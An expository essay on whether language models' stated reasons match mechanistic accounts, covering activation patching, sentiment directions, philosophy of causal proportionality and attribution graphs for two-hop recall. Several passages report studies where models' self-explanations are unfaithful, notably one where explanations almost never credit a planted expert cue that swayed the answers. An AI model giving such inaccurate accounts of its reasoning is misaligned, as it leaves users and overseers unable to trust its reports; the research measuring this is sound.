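# Comparing a language model's stated reasons with mechanistic accounts of its computation

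## Two kinds of explanation for one output

When asked why it gave an answer, a large language model usually replies with a reason in ordinary language, called a self-explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look inside the model to work out which parts and steps caused the answer, then test this mechanistic account by changing those parts and recording what happens. Comparing the two explanations is one way to find out whether the model's stated reason is true. This matters because people already rely on stated reasons when they debug a model or decide whether to trust it.

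Suppose a film review contains the sentence "The plot was terrible", and a model labels the review negative. Asked why, it answers "because the word was negative". A researcher studying the same output overwrites the model's internal state at layer 12, at the position of "terrible", with a state recorded on "wonderful". The researcher reports that this turns the label positive, and that most of the effect comes from a single direction in that state. The example, including the layer number, is invented, but the model's answer is ordinary. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, studied film-review explanations that consist of lists of emotional words, such as "fantastic" and "memorable".

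The researcher's finding does not directly confirm the model's reason, and a different finding would not have refuted it. The finding is about a direction at a particular layer and position. Relating it to the model's reason, which is about a word and its meaning, requires separate evidence that the direction represents negativity.

### Inside the model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which the model revises in a series of stages called layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

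Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. The multilayer perceptron transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the values already in the list, so the list acts as a running record for that token. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token it could write next. In the film example, the model produces the label at the end of the prompt, so any effect "terrible" had on the label must have reached that position through attention.

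A single number in these lists rarely has a clear meaning, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. This structure is usually a direction, and adding more of it to an activation pushes the output towards the concept. A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into any one discovery. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may represent refusal in other ways nobody has yet identified.

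The film example relied on activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. (Other papers use the names causal tracing and interchange intervention.) Lincroft and colleagues give a small case that takes three runs:

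- The model reads a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
- The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
- The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but this time the researcher replaces one activation with the saved activation from layer 20 at the token "Tower". The model now predicts "Paris".

The transplanted activation was enough, in that context, to produce the other answer. If the output had stayed "Rome", the researcher would have concluded that the information was elsewhere. One patch is weak evidence either way, so researchers repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

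### From a direction to a meaning

The Colosseum patch doesn't show what the transplanted activation represented. It might have represented "Paris", "France" or "the Eiffel Tower", with later layers computing the rest. When Lincroft and colleagues translated the activation into the nearest vocabulary items, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. The film example is ambiguous in the same way, because the patch transfers every difference between the model's activations for "wonderful" and "terrible" at once.

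*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The paper uses a distinction from philosophy to separate the two, calling the internal item the vehicle and the property it represents the content. A self-explanation refers to contents, while a raw patching result refers to vehicles. Comparing them requires a claim that a particular vehicle has a particular content, and that claim can be wrong even when the patching was done flawlessly.

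In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) try to supply that link. They use a second language model to extract the concepts from the first model's self-explanation. For each concept, they compute a direction by taking the first model's average activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. They then remove increasing amounts of that direction and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes. The faithfulness score is the share of the named concepts that affect this probability. On news articles that the models had classified correctly, average scores ranged from 54.6 per cent for the smallest Gemma 2 model to 96.0 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter one.

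The formula does not penalize an explanation for omitting real influences. An explanation that names four concepts, three of which matter, scores 0.75, while one that names a single real influence and omits nine others scores 1. The method also needs a prepared list of concepts with labelled examples, so it can only find influences the researchers thought to look for.

Agreement about location would be even weaker evidence. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses activation patching to test whether the same internal parts matter for the answer and for the explanation. Bhan and colleagues object that two computations can run through the same parts and carry different contents, and I think they are right in substance.

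A model also explains its answer in a separate computation, after it has produced the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested such explanations by planting a known cause. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a sentence in which "a domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. Across three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline near 22 per cent. Yet in three of the four models tested, the explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases.

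Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the model used the cue when generating its explanation, even though the explanation did not mention it. In the most promising case, editing a direction that encoded the cue shifted the explanation. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the shift did not depend on the cue's identity. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that such access is "not established", since the explanation might draw on the cue by some untested route.

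A model's stated reason can also be true even if the model didn't inspect its own computation to produce it. The same question arises when we compare people's reports with neural accounts. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explain their own behaviour using general theories about likely causes, and are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Their evidence came from experiments that varied the stimuli, not from brain recordings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies that sceptical readings of one of their best-known studies confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself.

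### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers how a physical system carries them out. A cash register, for example, solves the problem of addition, which is why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. It might add digits column by column, using gears or transistors. Two registers can produce the same totals even if they use different procedures and parts.

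"Because the word was negative" belongs mostly at the computational level. It relates a property of the input to the label and gives almost no procedure, though it suggests that the model judged a word rather than, for example, recognising the film. Researchers disagree about where the mechanistic account belongs. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put activation patching and circuits at the implementation level, alongside recordings from neurons. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that researchers can now study trained models at the level of representations and algorithms, provided they interpret what the activations represent.

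Both placements are reasonable because they apply to different stages of the work. "Patching layer 12 flips the label" describes implementation. "The model detects a negative word, then passes that verdict to the end of the prompt" describes an algorithm, and a researcher justifies it by showing what the activations represent. A self-explanation and a mechanistic account can contradict each other at that level. Causal abstraction, discussed below with price comparison, formally tests whether such a coarse description fits the detailed one. The coarser description is no less real than the detailed one. Williams and colleagues note that biologists study mechanisms in organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one.

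### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. Researchers had often confused the two. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which may be worse than no explanation.

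A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is mistaken. Users would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model decided. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a measure of faithfulness. Almost anyone would say "because the word was negative" about a bad review, so its plausibility is very weak evidence that it describes how the model decided.

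Researchers can test faithfulness without examining the model's internals. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to list the words needed to determine a review's sentiment. They then blanked out those words and asked for the sentiment again in a new session. If the list was faithful, the model should have been unable to answer. They also asked models to edit a review so that its sentiment flipped, and checked whether the model's own label flipped too. For film reviews, Llama 2 70B did well with the edits and badly with the word lists.

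The prompt had asked for necessary words, and the failed check shows that the listed words were not necessary. It does not show that the model ignored them. A review usually contains several signs of displeasure, so a model may use "terrible" and still make the same prediction without it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' edits changed their own predictions more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and how often this happened. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions that tests of self-explanations must allow for models' sensitivity to wording, which is a separate source of variation.

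Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Grading faithfulness this way allows for short reasons in everyday words, but it also means that a low score can have quite different causes.

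### False, coarse or vague

A stated reason is false when the factor it cites did not play the role claimed for it. This can be tested by changing that factor, holding the rest steady and seeing whether the output changes. Eftekharizadeh's experiment comes close to a clear case of a false reason. Anything an explanation cited from the question itself was present with or without the expert's sentence, so it cannot account for the jump in wrong answers, though it could still have contributed alongside that sentence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a related point about the reasoning that models write out before answering. When that reasoning fails to mention a hint, it may just be incomplete, because a verbal explanation compresses the process and cannot list every influence.

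Other reasons are true at a coarser level than the mechanistic account. If changing "terrible" to a positive word reliably changes the label, and swapping it for "dreadful" does not, then the word's negativity made a difference, and a reason that leaves out the layers and directions involved is not wrong for doing so. The sentiment case discusses how much detail a cause should include, which is the question of proportionality. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines faithfulness by the differences that matter to the interpreter and permits abstraction elsewhere. But nearly any reason can be defended after the fact as "true at a coarser level". Researchers can guard against this by fixing the level, and the interventions that would count against the reason, before they see the results.

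Some stated reasons are too vague to test. If the model had answered "because of the overall feel of the review", no patching result would count against it, since almost any direction could be part of an overall feel. In practice, one can check whether a reason helps anyone predict what the model will do with other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) ran this check with other models as the predictors. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best-performing models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Many self-explanations therefore have testable content, although a reason can predict behaviour well even if it describes something that only accompanies the real cause.

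The answer about the film review could fall under any of these headings, depending on how one reads it. If "the word" means "terrible" but the model relied on a one-star rating further down the page, the reason is false. If the model responded to the negativity of "terrible", through any internal mechanism, the reason is true but coarse. If "the word" could be any word in the review, and "negative" covers anything a critic might dislike, the reason is too vague to test by patching.

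## Sentiment: "because the word was negative"

Suppose a model labels "The acting was awful" negative and gives "a negative word" as its reason. Only "awful" carries any sentiment, so the model could have cited that specific token. It could also have cited the negative opinion that the whole sentence expresses. All three reasons fit the sentence, but they are different claims about what the label depends on.

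The differences show up when someone edits the sentence. Take each reason strictly, to mean that the model answers "negative" when the factor is present and "positive" when it is absent. The reasons then predict these labels:

| Edited sentence | "The token *awful*" | "A negative word" | "A negative opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was terrible | positive | negative | negative |
| The acting was superb | positive | positive | positive |
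| The acting was not awful | negative | negative | positive |

Most people would probably try "superb" first, but that edit can't separate the reasons. "Terrible" should rule out the token, since any competent model will classify terrible acting as negative. "Not awful" separates the word from the opinion only imperfectly, because people use the phrase as faint praise. A careful researcher would record how far the probability of "negative" falls, and would also try "The acting sent me to sleep", which expresses a negative opinion without an obviously negative word.

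None of these edits requires access to the model's internals. Internal evidence matters when we also ask whether anything inside the model represents negativity and whether the model uses it to choose the label.

### A direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a linear representation of sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small language models. They generated film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", followed by a prompt for a conclusion. The adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative. The researchers recorded the activations at the adjective and used five methods to find the direction that best separated positive reviews from negative ones.

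The simplest method averages the activations on positive adjectives and subtracts the average on negative ones. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels. Distributed alignment search, the most elaborate method, trains a direction so that swapping the part of an activation along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

The five methods found similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, it was at least 0.73 between the directions from any two methods, and at most 0.03 between any of them and a random direction. The k-means direction came from only thirty positive and thirty negative adjectives, but it also worked on ordinary web text. Of the words with the most extreme values along it, 78 per cent were on the correct side, as judged by GPT-4.

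That is still only a correlation. To test whether the model used the direction, Tigges and colleagues patched only the part of each activation that lay along it. On template reviews with new adjectives, the direction from distributed alignment search reversed the answer of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model every time. On phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film-review sentences with human ratings, it reversed 53.5 per cent of answers, compared with 14.8 per cent for the k-means direction and 0.6 per cent for a random one.

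The gap between 53.5 and 14.8 per cent may mean that distributed alignment search found the direction more precisely. Because its training rewards changing the answer, though, it may instead have found a direction that changes the output but plays little part in the model's normal processing. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge the risks of overfitting and unnatural activations, and they report the simpler methods partly as a check.

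They also measured how much accuracy a model loses without the direction. They tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model only on Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Erasing the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62 per cent, while erasing random directions changed it by less than 1 per cent. Guessing between the two labels would give 50 per cent, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance. The paper's abstract reports this loss as 76 per cent.

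In this model, a reason that cites negativity therefore has an internal counterpart that affects the label. But the model also uses other information, since its accuracy was still twelve points above chance after the researchers removed the sentiment direction. Even on the template reviews, when they patched GPT-2's sentiment circuit at the adjective and verb, replacing whole activations reversed 97 per cent of answers, while replacing only the sentiment component reversed 58 per cent. The name "sentiment direction" is also a verbal claim by the researchers and could itself be wrong, as the discussion of feature labels explains.

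### The word or the opinion

Negation shows which of the two properties the direction tracks. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of negated words, such as "Don't doubt it", and followed the activation at the negated word through GPT-2 small. In the first layers, "doubt" lay on the negative side of the sentiment direction. By the tenth layer, between 78 and 100 per cent of the negated words had crossed to the other side, depending on the method used to find the direction. The activation at "doubt" can reflect the negation because "don't" comes before it and attention carries information forward.

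So the direction seems to represent something like "a negative word" in early layers and something closer to "a negative opinion" in later ones. For "The acting was not awful", the model probably represents both at different layers, and the label depends on which one reaches the end of the prompt. Erasing the direction at every layer can't show this, because it removes both at once.

Later patching studies of GPT-2 support the idea of an early, word-level stage, but they differ on where context takes effect. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, found that the effect of a sentiment word hardly varied with the surrounding sentence in layers 0 to 3, but varied about nine times as much in the later layers. Negation and sarcasm had their largest effects in layer 11, the last one. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) finds that the effect of negation peaks around layers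 4 and 5, and that a handful of attention heads produce most of it.

The studies measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* scored GPT-2's sensitivity to negation. Hatua trained a separate classifier to read sentiment from GPT-2's final layer, then recorded how patching changed the classifier's prediction. Patching the layer right next to a classifier tends to change its prediction a lot, so Hatua's peak in the late layers is weak evidence that GPT-2 computes negation there.

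In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the sentiment direction itself in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which are newer than GPT-2 (2019). They had GPT-4o write up 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. They varied the tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic or restrained) and the audience (specialists, the general public, children or peers), which gave 3,536 texts. For each matched pair, they subtracted the model's activation on the negative version from its activation on the positive one.

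Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with median cosine similarities between 0.953 and 0.975. This confirms the central finding of Tigges and colleagues in larger models. But the shared direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference for an individual pair. Removing it left 83 to 91 per cent of the length, because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add. Some of the remainder varied consistently with tone and audience.

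Most of the model's sentiment may still lie along the shared direction. Two sentences with opposite outcomes differ in many words, and the subtraction picks up all of those differences. Du and colleagues also added the leftover tone components to Llama's activations while it was writing. In blind comparisons, judges preferred the altered outputs as better matches for the intended tone 92.8 per cent of the time, yet 98.7 per cent of the outputs kept the sentiment the prompt had asked for. If tone can change this much without changing the sentiment, then a reason that mentions negativity and ignores tone probably omits little that matters for a positive-or-negative label. It could omit a lot that matters for explaining why the model replied so stiffly to a complaint.

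### Red, scarlet and "awful"

The cause of an event can be described in several ways, and philosophers have long argued over whether one of these descriptions picks out *the* cause. Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) discusses a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red things. Sophie sees a scarlet patch and pecks. Did she peck because the patch was red, or because it was scarlet?

Yablo's answer is "because it was red". Sophie would have pecked at crimson too, so "scarlet" includes a detail that made no difference. "Because it was coloured" leaves out a detail that mattered, since she would have ignored a green patch. A cause should be proportional to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. Yablo went further and held that in this case the claim about red is true and the claim about scarlet is false.

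The title of Yablo's paper refers to a worry about minds. If physical events in the brain are enough to produce our behaviour, beliefs and pains may seem to play no part in causing it. One reply appeals to proportionality: the coarser mental description may be the one that fits the behaviour. A similar worry arises when a researcher has traced a label to particular activations and the model gives only a negative word as its reason.

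In the film review, "the token *awful*" corresponds to "scarlet" if "terrible" produces the same label. Yablo's argument then supports "a negative word" over the token. It doesn't help us choose between the word and the opinion, because Yablo's candidates differ only in how specific they are. Everything scarlet is red, and everything red is coloured. Negative words and negative opinions overlap, but either can occur without the other. "Not awful" contains a negative word without expressing a clearly negative opinion, and "sent me to sleep" expresses a negative opinion without a negative word. The word and the opinion are therefore rival hypotheses about the model, and we have to test them.

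In *Against proportionality* (2012), Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober reject the requirement altogether. As they state it, a claim that C caused E must include no more than was necessary to bring E about. In their counterexample, Y depends on X, and Y equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. Suppose X is 3. The claim "X being 3 caused Y to be 6" includes more than was necessary, since 22 would have had the same result, but it is hard to believe that the claim is false. By the same argument, "awful" did cause the negative label, even though "terrible" would have caused it too.

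Shapiro and Sober also rely on the idea that causal claims are contrastive, meaning that they compare what happened with some alternative, which speakers often leave unstated. The presence of "awful" rather than "superb" explains why the label was negative, but the presence of "awful" rather than "terrible" does not. On this view, citing the token is fine as long as the listener knows which alternative the speaker has in mind. Another critic, Thomas Bontly, regards proportionality as at most a norm of conversation. People say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, although other poisons would also have killed him.

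James Woodward accepts the counterexample and defends a weaker principle. In *Proportionality* (2021), he distinguishes two faults in causal claims. The first, which he calls falsity, is implying a dependence that doesn't exist, as "coloured" implies that Sophie would peck at green. The second, omission, is leaving out a dependence that does exist, as "scarlet" leaves out the other shades of red. A claim that omits something can still be true, and omission comes in degrees, so proportionality is a virtue that causal claims have to a greater or lesser extent.

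This distinction changes the ranking of the model's three possible reasons. Taken strictly, the token reason is false, because "terrible" has the same effect. Woodward's approach lets us read it more charitably, as a true claim that omits the other words with that effect. If the model handles negation properly, "a negative word" implies a dependence that doesn't exist, because "not awful" contains a negative word and gets a different label. It could then be the only false reason of the three, even though it sounds the most natural and was preferable to the token on Yablo's argument. If the model ignores negation, the false reason is "a negative opinion".

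If omission is a fault, a complete physical description of the patch and the pigeon seems to be a better explanation than "red", because it leaves nothing out. Woodward has answered this objection by saying that nobody ever has such a description. That answer is much less convincing for language models, because anyone with a copy of a model can record every weight and activation.

A better response is to ask what the reason is supposed to explain. In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward ties proportionality to the dependencies relevant to a specified effect. If the effect is the label, replacing "awful" with "terrible" doesn't change it, so the choice of word is superfluous detail. The choice does matter if the effect is the exact probability of "negative", which will almost certainly differ slightly between the two words. A user who asks why the review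 came out negative is asking about the label, so a researcher who scores the answer by small changes in probability is testing it against a different effect.

### Sentiment at the commas

Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment reaches the end of the prompt by two routes in GPT-2 small. Some attention heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the last occurrence of "movie", which has no sentiment of its own. Later heads then produce the answer by reading from "movie" as well as directly from the adjective and the verb. Tigges and colleagues call this gathering of sentiment at neutral positions "summarization".

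Commas played the same role in the larger Pythia model. The researchers wrote short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of them feels about an invitation to a gala. They measured how strongly the model favoured "excited" over "nervous", or the reverse. Patching whole phrases such as "John hates parties," reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75 per cent. Patching the words while holding the commas fixed reduced it by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent. (The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed throughout, so the model couldn't compensate by attending elsewhere.)

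The neutral positions mattered more when the answer was further away. In a version with full stops, patching the stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

Commas also mattered in real reviews. Erasing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered the 2.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 18 points, compared with 38 points when the researchers erased the direction everywhere. Replacing each comma's entire activation with that of an average comma lowered accuracy by 19 points. The commas' contribution to this task therefore seems to have been almost entirely sentiment.

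Other models store context at punctuation too, but they don't all depend on it. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from a single token's activation in OPT, Phi and Llama models. Punctuation and words such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. These results don't show whether the models use that information.

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models use the activations at punctuation, but on question answering rather than sentiment. In GPT-2's layers 7 to 11, performance stayed high when the researchers zeroed nearly every activation except those at full stops and question marks, and it collapsed when they zeroed only those. The result was much weaker in a DeepSeek model. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at a few layers but never both necessary and sufficient. Anyone who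 uses summarization to explain a new model's label should therefore first check for it in that model.

Where summarization does occur, "because the word was negative" can still be true. A comma carries negative sentiment because an earlier word did, and replacing "awful" with "superb" would change what the comma carries. The word affects the label through the comma. The stated reason leaves out that step, which only makes it a coarse explanation.

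The reason may be incomplete for a longer review, such as "The acting was awful, the script was lazy, and I left early." If the model combines the sentiment of all three clauses at a later punctuation mark, citing a single word omits other parts of the input that affected the label. This omission is more serious than leaving out the comma, because it misleads the user about which changes to the review would matter. The comma experiments don't show how often it happens. To find out, researchers would have to edit each clause separately.

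If the model had instead said, "When I chose the label, I looked straight back at the word *awful*," the finding could show that reason to be false. It describes a procedure, and in the party stories the words themselves accounted for only about half of the effect. "Because the word was negative" doesn't describe how the model used the word, so evidence about the procedure can't refute it.

### Scoring reasons by editing words

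Researchers usually score self-explanations of sentiment by altering the cited words, without examining sentiment directions or activations at commas inside the model. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the importance of every word in 100 Treebank sentences, then deleted words in order of importance and recorded how its stated confidence changed. They compared the ratings with those from two standard methods. Occlusion deletes one word at a time, while LIME deletes random groups of words and fits a simple linear model to the results.

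ChatGPT's ratings did about as well as occlusion and LIME. Removing the highest-rated words lowered its confidence by an average of 0.19 when it had explained before predicting and 0.27 when it had predicted first. The corresponding figures were 0.15 and 0.20 for occlusion, and 0.17 and 0.27 for LIME. But the three methods often disagreed about which words were important. Since quite different explanations got similar scores, the test probably could not tell good ones from bad ones.

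One cause was that ChatGPT's confidence hardly changed after small edits. Deleting a single word left it unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words in the explain-first condition and 54.5 per cent in the predict-first condition. In one example, ChatGPT gave 0.90 to a sentence about "one of the greatest" family adventure films. After the researchers deleted "greatest" and everything else of substance, leaving "One of the , movies .", it still gave 0.80. ChatGPT wrote these numbers in its reply, and it favoured round ones. Requesting the ratings also changed the behaviour under study, since accuracy was 92 per cent without them and 85 or 88 per cent with them.

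A newer study, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025), avoids the problem of written confidence scores by using open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. The researchers asked two versions of Tulu-2 to name the most important word in short Twitter posts. When they blanked out that word, the label changed in only 12 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 14 per cent for the larger one.

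Those scores should be judged against the best score a one-word explanation could get. Doi and colleagues also blanked out each word in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's label. In a sample of 1,000 posts, removing that word changed the label in only 34 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. Because the search covered every word in the post, a one-word explanation can hardly do better. The smaller model therefore achieved a little over a third of what was possible and the larger one a bit under half, which is poor but far from the near-total failure one might infer from the 12 per cent score.

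Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the words the search had found. The scores rose to 30 and 26 per cent, close to the ceiling. Training on the correct sentiment labels alone had almost no effect. The test can't show whether the models learned to detect what influenced them or learned which kinds of words usually influence a model like them.

Larger models also do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, models edited texts to reverse their own verdicts, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. When models were asked to identify the key evidence before editing, their edits more closely matched the passages that human annotators had marked, but reversed the verdict less often. This suggests that a model can cite the words a person would cite and still miss what its own answer depends on.

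All tests based on deletion remove several factors at once. Changing the sentence to "The acting was [blank]" removes the token "awful", the negative word and the stated negative opinion, as the "superb" edit does. Every version of the reason therefore gets the same result, whether or not the label changes. A good score is evidence that something about the word mattered, but finding out what requires edits such as "terrible" and "not awful".

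Blanked-out text is also unusual input, and a model might respond to it by guessing. Given "The acting was [blank]", it might guess that the missing word was an insult, but it could still have relied on "awful" when the word was there. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore seems too quick to suggest that an explanation citing sentiment-bearing words could count as unfaithful if the model keeps predicting a sentiment after all of them are removed, which the paper points out may happen.

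Even a perfect set of word edits would not show which internal route the model uses. A model that reads sentiment directly from "awful" and one that reads it from the activations at a comma could give the same label to every edited sentence. Activation patching can distinguish the two without changing the text.

The two kinds of test could be combined. A researcher would replace "awful" with "superb", changing the label to positive, and then restore only the sentiment component of the activation at that word to its value for "awful". If the label returned to negative, the word's negativity, as the model represents it, was enough to produce the original answer in that sentence. If the label stayed positive, other properties of the word may have produced the original answer, or the researcher may have found the wrong direction. Repeating this with "not awful" at early and late layers would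 help to distinguish the effect of the word from the effect of the opinion expressed. The studies above used these methods only separately. Tigges and colleagues didn't ask their models for reasons, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Doi and colleagues examined activations.

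## Two-step recall: a stated intermediate fact that can be found inside the model

Some stated reasons, such as "because the word was negative", cite a property of the text that the model has just read, while others cite a fact that the text doesn't contain. Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and explains, "Dallas is in Texas, and its capital is Austin." The question doesn't mention Texas, so if the explanation is true of the model, the model must have represented Texas before it answered, and that representation must have helped produce "Austin".

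The explanation also gets the geography right, but that doesn't show that the model reached its answer this way. A model that had memorized "Austin" as the answer to questions like this one could give the same explanation, because it has also learned that Dallas is in Texas. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a model generates such explanations without access to information about how it made its prediction, and therefore doubts that they involve real introspection.

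Researchers call this a two-hop question and Texas the bridge between the hops. A bridge is a much more definite target than "a negative word", so researchers can look for it and try replacing it.

### Building an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. The researchers then traced the steps with an attribution graph, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Circuit Tracing*.

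The method first replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network made of features that is easier to interpret. Each feature takes the model's activations at one layer as input and contributes to the perceptron outputs at that layer and later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the real outputs and penalizes it for using many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, but only a small fraction are active on any prompt. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

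The model with the transcoder installed is called the replacement model, and it is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. They add error terms, which supply the difference between the real perceptron outputs and the transcoder's version, and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

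Fixing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. It is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activity of the first feature and *w* is the total strength of the direct connections between them. The effects on a feature simply add up. If the "Dallas" features contributed 6 to a Texas feature, the "state" features 2 and an error term 1, the total would be 9, and the Texas feature would become active if its threshold were lower than that. (These numbers are invented.)

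In an attribution graph, the nodes are the features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and the links between them are these effects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the nodes and links that matter least to the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Finally, the researchers group by hand features that have related meanings and similar roles, and give each group a name such as "Texas".

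The corrections leave gaps. An error term has no incoming links, so where one matters, the graph can't trace the computation any further back. Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why the model moved it. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, now supports an extension by the OpenMOSS group that adds interpretable attention components, though only for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

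### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In Haiku's graph, the "Dallas" features activate a group of Texas features. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capital cities in general. Together, the two groups make "Austin" the likely answer. The graph matches the stated reason well, but it describes the corrected copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups before seeing the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the Texas features became less active and Haiku named other state capitals.

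They then replaced Texas. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the California features. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they pushed the Texas features to minus two times their normal activity and switched on the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes five such swaps:

| Features that replaced Texas | Strength of the inserted features | New answer | Probability |
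|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is much stronger evidence than the suppression test, because damaging almost any important part of a model will spoil its answer, but damage alone wouldn't make Haiku name the capital of whichever place the researchers inserted. Haiku must have a later step that takes a place and retrieves its capital.

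The swaps don't show how much Haiku relied on that step in the original run. Lindsey and colleagues used activity levels well outside the normal range, especially for the places that are not US states. They suggest that the features for those places may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

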